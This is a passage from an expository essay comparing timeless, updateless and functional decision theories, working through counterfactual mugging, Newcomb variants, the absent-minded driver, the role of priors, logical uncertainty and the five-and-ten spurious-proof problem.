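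Yudkowsky argued that ordinary causal graphs fail to account for some correlations. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, someone sets two calculators to compute 123 × 456, then sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. We have examined both machines completely but have not done the multiplication. Under the standard rules for causal graphs, if neither of two events affects the other and we know all their common causes, we should learn nothing about one by observing the other. But if the calculator on Mars displays 56,088, we can conclude that the one on Venus does too.

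Two sealed envelopes containing copies of the same letter would also be correlated, but reading the letter before sealing them would remove the correlation. The correlation between the calculators can't be removed this way, because there is nothing physical left to inspect. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

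An agent's decision is also the result of a computation. The 2009 post *Decision theory* describes TDT's graph as having a node for a "Platonic" computation, which leads both to the agent's decision and to the beliefs of anyone who predicts it accurately. A TDT agent treats its choice as setting this node. If C is the output of the computation and K is what the agent knows about the rest of the universe, TDT picks the action a with the highest

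Σ P(C = a → o; K) × U(o)

where the sum is over outcomes o, and the arrow stands for Pearl's operation performed on C.

In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are both downstream of C. Setting C to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting C to "two boxes" makes it 99% likely to be empty, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is not downstream of C. The agent already knows that it wants to smoke, since this desire is an input to the computation, and can infer from it that it probably has the lesion. Choosing to smoke gives no further evidence of the lesion, so the agent smokes. Yudkowsky added that the theory, as he had formulated it, does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own preferences.

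### Why a TDT agent pays the driver but not Omega

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a TDT agent that has reached the city knows that the driver rescued it. But the rescue is downstream of C, because the driver based her decision on what the agent would do in the city. The agent therefore recalculates whether it would have been rescued. It concludes that the driver would have left it in the desert if it had decided not to pay, so it pays.

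In counterfactual mugging, no arrow runs from the agent's computation to the coin. The agent treats tails as fixed, so it leaves Omega's $10,000 prize out of its calculation and values paying at −$100.

TDT is therefore already partly updateless. A TDT agent holds its observations fixed, except those about the effects of its own output.

Not everyone agreed that TDT refuses to pay Omega. When *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* raised the question on the forum in 2010, one commenter replied that TDT was underspecified. The commenter said that Nesov believed one could set the theory up by hand to pay, but that others were sceptical.

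In a discussion of an alien-abduction variant of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter argued that a suitable graph can make a TDT agent agree with any UDT decision. The graph would have to include the world where the coin landed heads as something the agent cares about, and the payment there would then be downstream of C. The commenter accepted that TDT doesn't naturally produce such a graph. Another participant replied that making one theory copy another by changing what the agent values isn't interesting.

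The reply seems right. If the graph includes both worlds and the agent gives each a weight of ½ whatever it has seen, the agent is using UDT's weights. The modified graph doesn't explain why an agent that knows the coin landed tails should use them.

### Removing facts one at a time

An earlier version of LessWrong's entry on UDT compared the theories in terms of precommitment. According to that version, an agent using either theory considers what it would have committed itself to do. A TDT agent does this given everything it has observed so far, while a UDT agent does it without any observations.

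Taken literally, this comparison gives the wrong result for the hitchhiker. Given that the agent is already in the city, it would gain nothing from having committed to pay, yet TDT tells it to pay. The comparison works only for background facts, meaning facts that don't depend on the agent's own output, such as the result of the coin toss.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Dai set out a series of theories leading from TDT to UDT, but it is possible to reconstruct one. Let I be the set of background facts that the agent takes into account, which may include all those it has learned, some of them or none. Let c be a complete description of the background, and let U(c, π) be the utility that results from c if the agent follows policy π. Each choice of I gives a rule under which the agent picks the policy with the highest

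V_I(π) = Σ P(c | I) × U(c, π)

The agent then takes the action that this policy assigns to what it has observed. If I contains every background fact the agent has learned, the rule is TDT except that the agent chooses a policy instead of an act. If I is empty, P(c | I) is the prior, and the formula becomes the one UDT1.1 uses to score policies branch by branch.

In counterfactual mugging, let p be the probability of heads given I. Paying is worth p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100, so the agent pays if p is above 1/101. Suppose the agent has learned that Omega is offering the game, that it rained yesterday and that the coin landed tails. Let g be the prior probability that Omega offers this game.

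| Facts in I | Probability of heads | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game, the rain and tails | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |
| The game and tails | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |
| The game and the rain | ½ | $4,950 | Pay |
| The game | ½ | $4,950 | Pay |
| None | ½ if Omega offers the game | g × $4,950 | Pay |

The last row assumes that the agent's prior doesn't include an equally likely being that punishes people for paying Omega.

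The choice changes exactly when the coin's result is removed from I, and forgetting about the rain makes no difference. But the agent must also leave out anything that reveals the result. Omega asks for money only after tails, so an agent that ignored the coin but took Omega's request into account would still conclude that the coin landed tails.

The change is sudden because the agent knows the result for certain. Suppose instead that it learns the result only from a witness who is correct with probability r, whichever way the coin lands. If the witness reports tails, the probability of heads is 1 − r, and the agent pays if r is below 100/101, or about 99.01%. Paying has an expected value of $1 if the witness is 99% reliable and −$49.50 if 99.5% reliable.

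Between the two extremes, an agent can make plans that it will not carry out. In the version described earlier, Omega asks for $100 after either result and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the other. An agent that sees heads and includes this in I prefers to pay only after tails, because it would then receive $10,000 without paying anything. If it sees tails and includes that in I, it prefers to pay only after heads. The agent therefore refuses after either result, expecting that it would have paid after the other, and gets nothing.

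When I is empty, both selves pick the same policy, so each can rely on the other to follow it. The same is true if I contains only facts that the agent takes into account whichever way the coin lands. Being updateless about the coin is therefore enough to solve this problem, and the agent doesn't have to ignore everything else it knows.

### An agent that rewrites itself ever earlier

UDT might also be a limit of TDT in another sense, given the argument that an agent should adopt the program it would have chosen for itself. Yudkowsky had already said in his July 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory* that an agent expecting many problems like counterfactual mugging would modify itself to pay.

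The result depends on when the agent can rewrite itself and which theory it follows until then. Yudkowsky considered a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. It would use TDT for problems in which its source code has a physical effect after 7 a.m., but keep using CDT for problems in which that effect came earlier. A CDT agent and a TDT agent that rewrite themselves at 7 a.m. would behave as follows in counterfactual mugging.

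| Timing | Former CDT agent | Former TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omega scans the agent after 7 a.m., and the agent then learns that the coin landed tails | Pays | Pays |
| Omega scans the agent before 7 a.m., but the agent learns of tails after 7 a.m. | Refuses | Pays |
| The agent learns of tails before 7 a.m. | Refuses | Refuses |

A TDT agent can still benefit from rewriting itself after Omega has scanned it, because it treats Omega's prediction as depending on its decision to do so. If it rewrites itself at 6 a.m. instead, it will also pay in cases where it learns the result between 6 and 7.

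The earlier the agent rewrites itself, the less it knows at the time, and the more it behaves like a UDT agent. But it can't rewrite itself before someone switches it on, and by then it already has whatever information its designers gave it, which might include the result of Omega's coin toss.

In August 2009, Nesov accepted that TDT agents could modify themselves to be more like UDT agents, but he was not impressed by this connection, saying it was the same argument as the one about CDT agents modifying themselves to follow TDT. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory* holds that both CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. If TDT agents' willingness to become more like UDT agents made UDT a limiting case of TDT, then TDT would likewise be a limiting case of both CDT and EDT.

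A TDT agent might also want to change in a way unrelated to ignoring observations. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a contest in which someone submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs. The TDT programs have the submitted program's source code, but can't tell whether they are facing it or another TDT program. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

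If the submitted program follows CDT, a TDT program that cooperates has an even chance of getting 5 or 0, an average of 2.5. If the TDT program defects, it expects its opponent to defect too and gets 1. The TDT program therefore cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6. A submitted TDT program would cooperate and get only 5. The commenter concluded that a TDT agent playing in person would rewrite itself to defect, if it could and the stakes were high enough.

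Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which other agents respond only to what the agent does. In this contest, the other agents also respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. He suggested that the TDT programs might do better by defecting against any CDT program, which would remove the incentive to submit one. One problem he had left open was how such agents should negotiate without communicating.

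### Differences that remain without any observations

In August 2009, Dai noticed another difference and described Yudkowsky's proposal as a "causal" version of TDT and his own as an "evidential" one. In Dai's version, the agent provisionally assumes that its program is logically equivalent to some strategy, then works out what else would be true, without cutting any arrows in a graph.

A puzzle from Drescher shows why the cutting is useful. An agent can choose between actions worth $1, $2 and so on. It has worked out that the seventh is worth $7 and is now considering the sixth. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it reasons that if it picked the sixth, the sixth would have to be worth at least $7, which contradicts its actual value of $6. A TDT agent avoids the contradiction because setting C cuts the arrows into C, so it can't infer anything about the reasons that would have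 led to that output.

Dai answered that his program would not make this inference either. It would replace its own output in the world program with "the sixth action", run the rest of the calculation and find that it gets $6. Yudkowsky thought this left the difficult part to Dai's "mathematical intuition" module, which would still need a rule for what to conclude from the assumed output. He proposed that causal graphs could supply that rule. He thought Dai's method might work without a graph if the agent were completely separate from a world it could simulate in full, but real agents are part of the world they predict.

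On the other hand, TDT has to be given the graph. In the discussion of the alien-abduction variant of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter called it a step forward that a UDT agent works out what depends on it from the definitions of its actions and utility. But Dai had not said how the agent should do this.

The two methods often lead to the same choice once the agent stops updating. The XOR blackmail problem illustrates why. An agent's house may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor knows whether the house has termites and can foresee how the agent will respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or if it has termites and the agent won't.

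An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though paying cannot remove them. If t is the prior probability of termites, a policy of paying has an expected cost of t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of only t × $1,000,000. An updateless agent refuses whether it conditions on its policy or sets it in a graph, because the policy doesn't change the probability of termites under either method.

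The other remaining difference is that TDT, like UDT1.0, chooses single acts instead of a whole policy. Removing information does not change this. In the $10-or-$20 game, a TDT agent that ignored the coin could still get stuck at $10, as a UDT1.0 agent can.

For Nesov, the main difference was that UDT chooses a whole strategy, while TDT chooses an action in each state of knowledge. He also called UDT a "rather vacuous statement", because choosing the best strategy in advance is consistent by definition and leaves open how to find it. Yudkowsky thought this was unfair to Dai's version, in which the agent reaches the right decision in the situation it finds itself in, without having to choose a strategy once and for all from a privileged starting point.

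### Where functional decision theory fits

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky described what UDT would look like if combined with TDT. The agent would have a causal graph for every possible universe and never update the weights it gives them. It would set the output of its computation everywhere that computation receives the same inputs, including in universes Omega only imagines. It would then choose the output with the highest weighted utility.

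Functional decision theory (FDT) is close to this combination. Yudkowsky and Soares say that something "subjunctively depends" on a decision function if it would change were the function's output different. For example, when two calculators work on the same sum, what each displays subjunctively depends on the answer. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours aren't linked in this way, because choosing a green one in place of the first would not change the colour of the second.

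An FDT agent follows TDT in asking what would happen if its decision function had a different output, and in changing everything that subjunctively depends on that output. But like a UDT agent, it doesn't update on its observations before comparing outputs, so it pays Omega.

FDT also shares a difficulty with TDT's added node. A function's output is a matter of logic, so asking what would happen if it were different is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory answer FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They argue that the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians can reason about a conjecture without knowing whether it contradicts itself.

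Their paper mostly describes agents that choose acts, but a footnote says that in the version they prefer, agents choose policies. Soares recalls that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal graphs and hopes instead for a method that works by conditioning under logical uncertainty.

| Theory | Observations held fixed | How the agent evaluates an option | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Those that don't depend on its output | Sets a node in a graph | An act |
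| FDT as mostly presented | None | Sets a node in a graph | An act |
| FDT as its authors prefer it | None | Sets a node in a graph | A policy |
| UDT1.0 | None | Conditions on a logical fact | An act |
| UDT1.1 | None | Conditions on a logical fact | A policy |

### Separating the two questions

A later formalism, presented in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), separates the question of whether to update from that of what a choice affects. It adds a node to the causal graph for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy, called its decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent she is dealing with.

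An updateful agent chooses its decision and conditions on what it has observed, while an updateless agent chooses its decision rule without conditioning on its observations. Either kind of agent can evaluate its options in three ways, which gives six theories. An evidential agent conditions on the choice, a causal agent intervenes on it as a physical event, and a functional agent intervenes on it as a logical fact that may also determine what the agent's copies do.

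| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
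| Updateless functional (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, all three updateless agents take one box and all three updateful agents take both. In the prisoner's dilemma, becoming updateless makes no difference because the players observe nothing before they choose. A causal agent defects because it doesn't think its own rule affects its copy's, even though the same source code produces both. Making CDT updateless therefore doesn't turn it into UDT.

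MacDermott and colleagues say that to act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on its observations. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule makes a difference to an agent that still conditions on its observations. The $10-or-$20 game seems to be such a problem, because an agent that has seen heads can still get the $20 by choosing its whole rule.

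TDT falls between the updateful and updateless versions of the functional theory because it updates on some observations and not others. The updateful version, which the researchers believe nobody had described before, takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, where TDT should take one. The full box is an effect of the agent's predicted choice, so a TDT agent recalculates its contents, just as a hitchhiker who follows TDT recalculates whether the driver would have rescued it.

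Dai's UDT is also hard to classify. He intended it to be evidential, but according to MacDermott and colleagues, it seems to disagree with the updateless evidential theory about the smoking lesion. They prefer to group it with FDT, though they note that neither theory is defined precisely enough for a proper comparison. They also suspect that the updateless evidential theory is an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined. A practical advantage of the evidential theory is that an agent can learn the probabilities it needs by observing similar agents, whereas nobody has yet explained how an agent could discover by experiment what would follow if a logical fact were different.

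### Which senses of "limit" hold

An updateless theory is the exact limit of TDT if the agent still decides by setting a node in a graph, as in TDT, but chooses whole policies and takes fewer and fewer background facts into account. That limit is the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which resembles UDT1.1 but isn't the theory Dai proposed. If the agent keeps choosing single acts, the limit is FDT as they mostly present it, and the agent can still fail to coordinate with its other selves.

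Getting from there to Dai's theory means replacing the graph with conditioning on logical facts. This seems to change few choices once the agent has stopped updating, but it gives a different account of what depends on a decision, and making the agent forget more would not produce that account.

The limit based on self-modification is weaker. A TDT agent that rewrites itself earlier becomes updateless about more of what it will learn, but never about what it knew at the start. CDT and EDT agents that rewrite themselves early enough would also pay Omega, so the fact that TDT agents would too doesn't show that TDT is especially close to UDT.

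## Does the theory presuppose perfect information?

A UDT agent ignores its observations when it compares policies, but it needs a great deal of information before it observes anything. Its prior has to cover every situation that could arise, and it has to know how the world would respond to each policy. Whether this counts as "perfect information" depends on what the phrase means. UDT still works if the agent can't see what others have done, isn't sure of the rules, forgets where it is or faces an unreliable predictor.

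### Hidden moves and unknown rules

In game theory, a game has perfect information if every player, when choosing, knows all earlier moves, including those made by chance. Chess has perfect information, but poker doesn't, because players can't see each other's cards.

UDT doesn't need perfect information in this sense. A policy only has to specify what the agent does given what it can see. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see whether the predictor has filled the opaque box, and UDT recommends taking one box anyway.

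Hidden information can even be the reason that being updateless is an advantage. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a game in which Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff gives him a reason to be honest. He can't see Alice, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

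Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents either way. Her expected losses are:

- Show low cards: ½ × $0 + ½ × $1 = 50 cents
- Never show a card: ½ × 25 cents + ½ × 25 cents = 25 cents

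An updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden. This costs her 25 cents but saves 75 cents for the self who would have had a high card. Demski and Garrabrant consider the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. If Bob could see the card, the game would have perfect information and Alice's policy would make no difference.

Complete information is a different condition, under which the players know the rules of the game, including one another's options and preferences. In three papers from 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi showed how to analyse games without it. He treated the unknown facts as the result of a chance move at the start of the game and gave each possibility a probability.

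A UDT agent can do the same. Suppose it thinks there is a probability s that the being asking for $100 is Omega. Otherwise, it is a swindler who tells everyone that the coin landed tails and never pays out. A policy of paying is then worth

s × $4,950 − (1 − s) × $100

so the agent should pay if s is above about 2%. It doesn't have to know which game it is playing. But its prior must include both games, with the rules of each, so Harsanyi's method only changes where the agent's knowledge of the rules has to come in.

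### A driver who forgets

A player with perfect recall remembers all its own moves and what it knew when it made them. The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the idea in 1953. Without perfect recall, a player's best plan can look wrong when it is time to carry it out, even if nobody is predicting the player's choices.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example, the absent-minded driver. The driver's route has two intersections that look the same, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

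Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The driver can do better by choosing at random. If p is the probability of continuing at each intersection, the expected value is

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives an expected value of 4/3.

The puzzle arises when the driver reaches an intersection. Drivers who follow the plan always reach the first intersection, but reach the second only two-thirds of the time. The probability of being at the first is therefore 3/5. If the driver treats that probability as fixed and chooses p again for the rest of the trip, the expected value is

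3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The best p is now 1/3. Every trip includes at least one intersection, so the driver has learned nothing unexpected, yet he seems to have a reason to abandon the plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no real inconsistency. A driver at one intersection controls only the choice made there, and should take the choice at the other as given. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, which also averages 1.6. The driver is indifferent and so has no reason to depart from the plan.

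Thirding gives this probability of 3/5, so this is another case in which a CDT agent that accepts thirding can settle on the best policy. Cooper and colleagues credit that result to Piccione and Rubinstein.

This solution works only if the driver can randomise. Otherwise, the best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1, but neither choice is stable. If the driver expects to continue at the other intersection, they are equally likely to be at either one, so leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 4 = 2. If the driver expects to leave at the other intersection, continuing now looks better.

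UDT carries out the best plan in both cases. Dai wrote a world program for this problem that calls S at each intersection. The inputs differ only in a string of random digits, and S returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings. The calculation never uses the probability of being at the first intersection.

The agent can therefore forget what it has done and where it is. But it must either remember its plan or keep the prior and the map of the road that it needs to work the plan out again at each intersection.

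### An unreliable predictor

UDT doesn't need a perfect predictor either. Suppose Omega's predictions are correct with probability a, both for agents who would pay and for those who would refuse. With the standard stakes, the two policies are worth:

- Pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × a × $10,000
- Refuse if asked: ½ × (1 − a) × $10,000

Paying is worth $10,000 × a − $5,050 more than refusing, where a is Omega's accuracy, so the agent should pay if a is above 50.5%. At 60% accuracy, paying is worth $950 more.

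Newcomb's problem requires even less accuracy. With the usual payoffs, taking one box is the better policy at any accuracy above 50.05%.

An agent that is unsure of Omega's accuracy can use its average estimate, because the advantage of paying increases linearly with the accuracy a. If the agent thinks Omega is equally likely to be 50% or 60% accurate, it can use 55%, which makes paying worth $450 more than refusing.

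The assumption that Omega is equally accurate about both kinds of agent matters, though. Suppose Omega predicts that everyone will pay. If 99% of people would pay, Omega will be right 99% of the time, but an agent gains nothing by being disposed to pay. To evaluate its policies, the agent needs to know how Omega's prediction would change if the agent's policy were different, and it can't infer this from Omega's overall accuracy alone.

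### What the earlier self must foresee

Demski and Garrabrant call UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but they add that "it only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations."

"Embedded Agency" contrasts two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game and can hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He knows exactly what each sequence of button presses would do, so he could choose a complete policy before he started to play. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect, so she is smaller than it and can't hold a full model of it in her head. She has to be able to think of new possibilities, so her earlier self didn't know enough to make all her decisions for her.

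UDT treats its agent like Alexei. The environment in the general formula for UDT1.1 specifies how likely each observation is given each history and policy, and the agent has this information before it makes its first choice. The agent also has a prior over any such environments it can't tell apart. The usual Bayesian version of this prior assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

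The forum user Diffractor, who tried to turn UDT into a workable algorithm in a series of posts, complained that the theory hides this information in the problem statement. An agent that learns from experience has to collect its data, whereas a UDT1.1 agent uses far more data but receives it all at the start, with no explanation of where it came from. This is easy to miss in counterfactual mugging because Nesov could describe how Omega responds to both policies in one sentence.

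A slightly larger problem shows how much data the theory can require. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps and observes either a 0 or a 1 after each choice. There is one possible observation history at the first choice (the empty one), two at the second, four at the third, and 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023 decision points. A policy specifies one of two actions at each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

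Describing an ordinary environment, which doesn't respond to policies, requires the probability of observing a 1 after each possible sequence of observations and actions. For the ten-step problem, that means 699,050 probabilities, which would fit easily on a phone.

If the next observation can depend on the whole policy, a full description of one environment needs a separate probability for each history under each policy. That is 1,023 × 2¹⁰²³ probabilities, a number with 311 digits. An agent that is unsure which environment it is in needs such a description for every candidate.

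Some environments have much shorter descriptions. "Omega pays if the agent would pay" covers every policy, however many there are. But someone has to know that this description is correct, or at least give it a reasonable probability. The theory doesn't explain how an agent could come to know this.

### Why no agent can do well everywhere

Diffractor argued that no agent can start without such knowledge and still do well in every environment that responds to its policy. The argument uses an idea from learning theory, which studies when an agent can learn to do well in any environment from a given set.

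Not every set allows this. Suppose someone has to learn which of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits have some property. If the property could be any set of strings at all, seeing the answers for 1,000 of them reveals nothing about the other 24, so the learner has to see every string. Learning from fewer examples is possible only if the property is known to follow some simpler pattern. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

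The set of environments that respond to policies is even larger. For any policy, there is an environment that gives the agent a utility of 1 if it follows that exact policy and 0 if it would deviate in even one situation. The ten-step problem has 2¹⁰²³ of these environments, and each policy succeeds in exactly one of them.

Ordinary environments can have passwords too, such as a lock that opens only after a particular sequence of ten actions. But there are only 1,024 such sequences, so an agent allowed to keep trying will eventually find the right one. A policy password also covers what the agent would have done in situations it never reached, and there are far too many policies to try them all. In a single run, the agent visits ten of the 1,023 decision points, but it fails if its policy gives a wrong response at any of the other 1,013.

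A prior doesn't avoid this problem. If the agent gives every password environment the same probability, all its policies have the same expected utility, so UDT doesn't favour any of them. UDT can single out a policy only if the prior makes some environments more likely than others. Diffractor concluded that research on UDT had stalled because people were considering too many environments at once, and that progress required assumptions about how the world responds to policies.

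Such assumptions can make a large difference. Suppose each action changes the probability of each observation by a fixed amount, whatever the agent would do elsewhere. A full description of the ten-step problem then takes about a million numbers.

The argument shows that an agent's success depends on having a prior that suits the world it is in. It doesn't show that UDT gives bad advice, because UDT is only meant to achieve the best average result according to the prior, and it does so even if most environments in the prior are hopeless.

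### Learning how the world responds

Demski and Garrabrant describe a difficulty for an agent that tries to discover by experiment how the world responds to it. Many learning programs occasionally take a random action to find out what it does. Suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee one random theft, or may not think it worth punishing. The agent would then have evidence that stealing is profitable, even though an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

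As with the self-driving cars that chose at random each day, the experiment doesn't show how others would treat a fixed policy. The agent could learn this by adopting a policy for long enough that others respond to it, but it can do this for only a tiny fraction of the possible policies and can't observe how others would have responded to the rest.

Having to learn this information can also make the agent's different selves disagree. In standard UDT, they all rank policies the same way because they share a prior and a description of how the world responds. Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* points out that if they have to learn how their actions affect other branches, they may reach different conclusions and work against one another.

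For example, suppose that in the version of counterfactual mugging where Omega asks for $100 after either result, the self that sees heads finds evidence that Omega is reliable, while the self that sees tails finds evidence that Omega guesses at random. The first pays and the second refuses. Neither has given its own branch extra weight, but they no longer agree about what effects their choices have. Weighting the branches evenhandedly is therefore not enough for the selves to coordinate.

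### Doesn't every Bayesian theory need a prior?

A defender of UDT can reply that its rivals have the same problem. CDT and EDT agents also need probabilities, and Bayesian ones get them by updating a prior. That prior also has to include a possibility before evidence can favour it.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book laid the foundations of modern Bayesian decision theory, recognised this limit in his own work. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." His theory follows the first: a person chooses a plan that allows for everything that might happen. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes Savage's admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess this way.

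According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage firmly held that Bayesian theory is valid only in a "small world", where one can always plan for every contingency before acting. In a large world, some contingencies can't be planned for until they arise. On this view, UDT's need for foresight is a familiar limitation of Bayesian theory, so it would be unfair to hold it against UDT alone.

The reply is right about where the problem comes from, but UDT depends on its prior more heavily than an updating theory does. For one thing, an updating agent's problem shrinks as it goes along. After five observations in the ten-step problem, it has 31 decision points left and 2³¹ (about two billion) possible ways to respond. After nine, it only has to choose between two actions. A UDT1.1 agent has to compare all 2¹⁰²³ policies at every step, even the last, unless it knows that its remaining choices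 make no difference in other branches.

An updating agent can also recover from a poor prior. If two such agents start with different probabilities that a coin is fair, and neither has ruled out the truth, they will come to agree after watching enough tosses, because the evidence gradually outweighs their priors.

A UDT agent can learn in this way about anything that its branches have in common. Suppose that, according to its prior, Omega's coin very likely lands tails almost every time, but the agent then watches Omega toss the coin a hundred times and sees about fifty heads. It has that record whether the next toss lands heads or tails. Nearly all the prior probability of seeing such a record comes from the possibility that the coin is fair, so the agent's best policy is to pay after seeing it.

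Evidence doesn't help when the agent's policy matters in branches where that evidence never appears. Suppose the prior includes a second being, which never tosses a coin and takes $10,000 from anyone who would have paid Omega. Let g be the prior probability of meeting Omega, and h the prior probability of meeting the second being instead. A policy of paying is worth

g × $4,950 − h × $10,000

The agent refuses to pay if h is more than about half of g. Even if it meets Omega and finds conclusive proof that the second being doesn't exist, it keeps h at its original value. If the agent's designers set h too high by mistake, no observation can correct the error. An agent that took into account which being it had met, but ignored how the coin had landed, would drop the second being from its calculation and pay.

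## Can an agent with limited computing power follow the theory?

An agent with a well-chosen prior still has to work out what the prior implies about each policy, and a real agent can't finish all that calculation before it has to act. In 2009, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* left this calculation to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and described mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

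### What the mathematical intuition would have to do

In Dai's model of counterfactual mugging, Omega's method of prediction is itself a program. The agent can read its code, but that isn't the same as knowing what it will output. Before choosing, the agent has to judge how much more likely Omega's program is to output "pay" if its own program does. It needs two abilities to do this:

- It must assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor disproved. Uncertainty of this kind is called logical uncertainty.
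- It must work out what would follow if its program returned an answer that the program does not in fact return. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so this means reasoning from a false mathematical statement. Such a hypothetical is a logical counterfactual.

Ordinary probability theory provides neither. It requires an agent to give probability 1 to everything that follows from what it already knows. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires the agent to be certain of it. But an agent that has never calculated the digit can't do better than giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10.

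A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if someone proves the statement, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is 7" settles near 10 cents. If a program only outputs numbers in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this without anyone running the program on every input.

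A logical inductor helps with logical uncertainty, but it doesn't explain what would follow from a statement the agent knows to be false.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. But suppose it understands its own program well enough to be certain that it will. To evaluate the other option, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $5:

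P(outcome | takes $5) = P(outcome and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

The UDT formulas run into the same division by zero, because they also condition on the agent's program returning a particular answer. Ignoring observations doesn't help, since an agent that knows its own code can work out what it will do without observing anything.

One could make the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, but this can lead it to misjudge its options. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the better action, it should conclude that it is damaged, and it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. That payment can make the better action look worse, even though taking it would not cause any damage.

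An agent that reasons by proof instead of probability can go wrong in a more surprising way. Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. The rest of the world is a program that pays whatever amount the agent takes.

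Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search will find the proof, and the agent will take the $5 because $5 is more than $0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
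3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can prove step 3, because the argument concerns only how two short programs run. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, if one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", one can prove P. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Taking the $10 appears to be worth nothing only because the agent won't take it. Thinking for longer causes the mistake here, since an agent that gave up before finding the proof would take the $10 by default. The agent's rule treats the two bills differently, because only a proof in favour of the $5 can change its choice. But if the agent instead acted on whichever proof it found first, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched.

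### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

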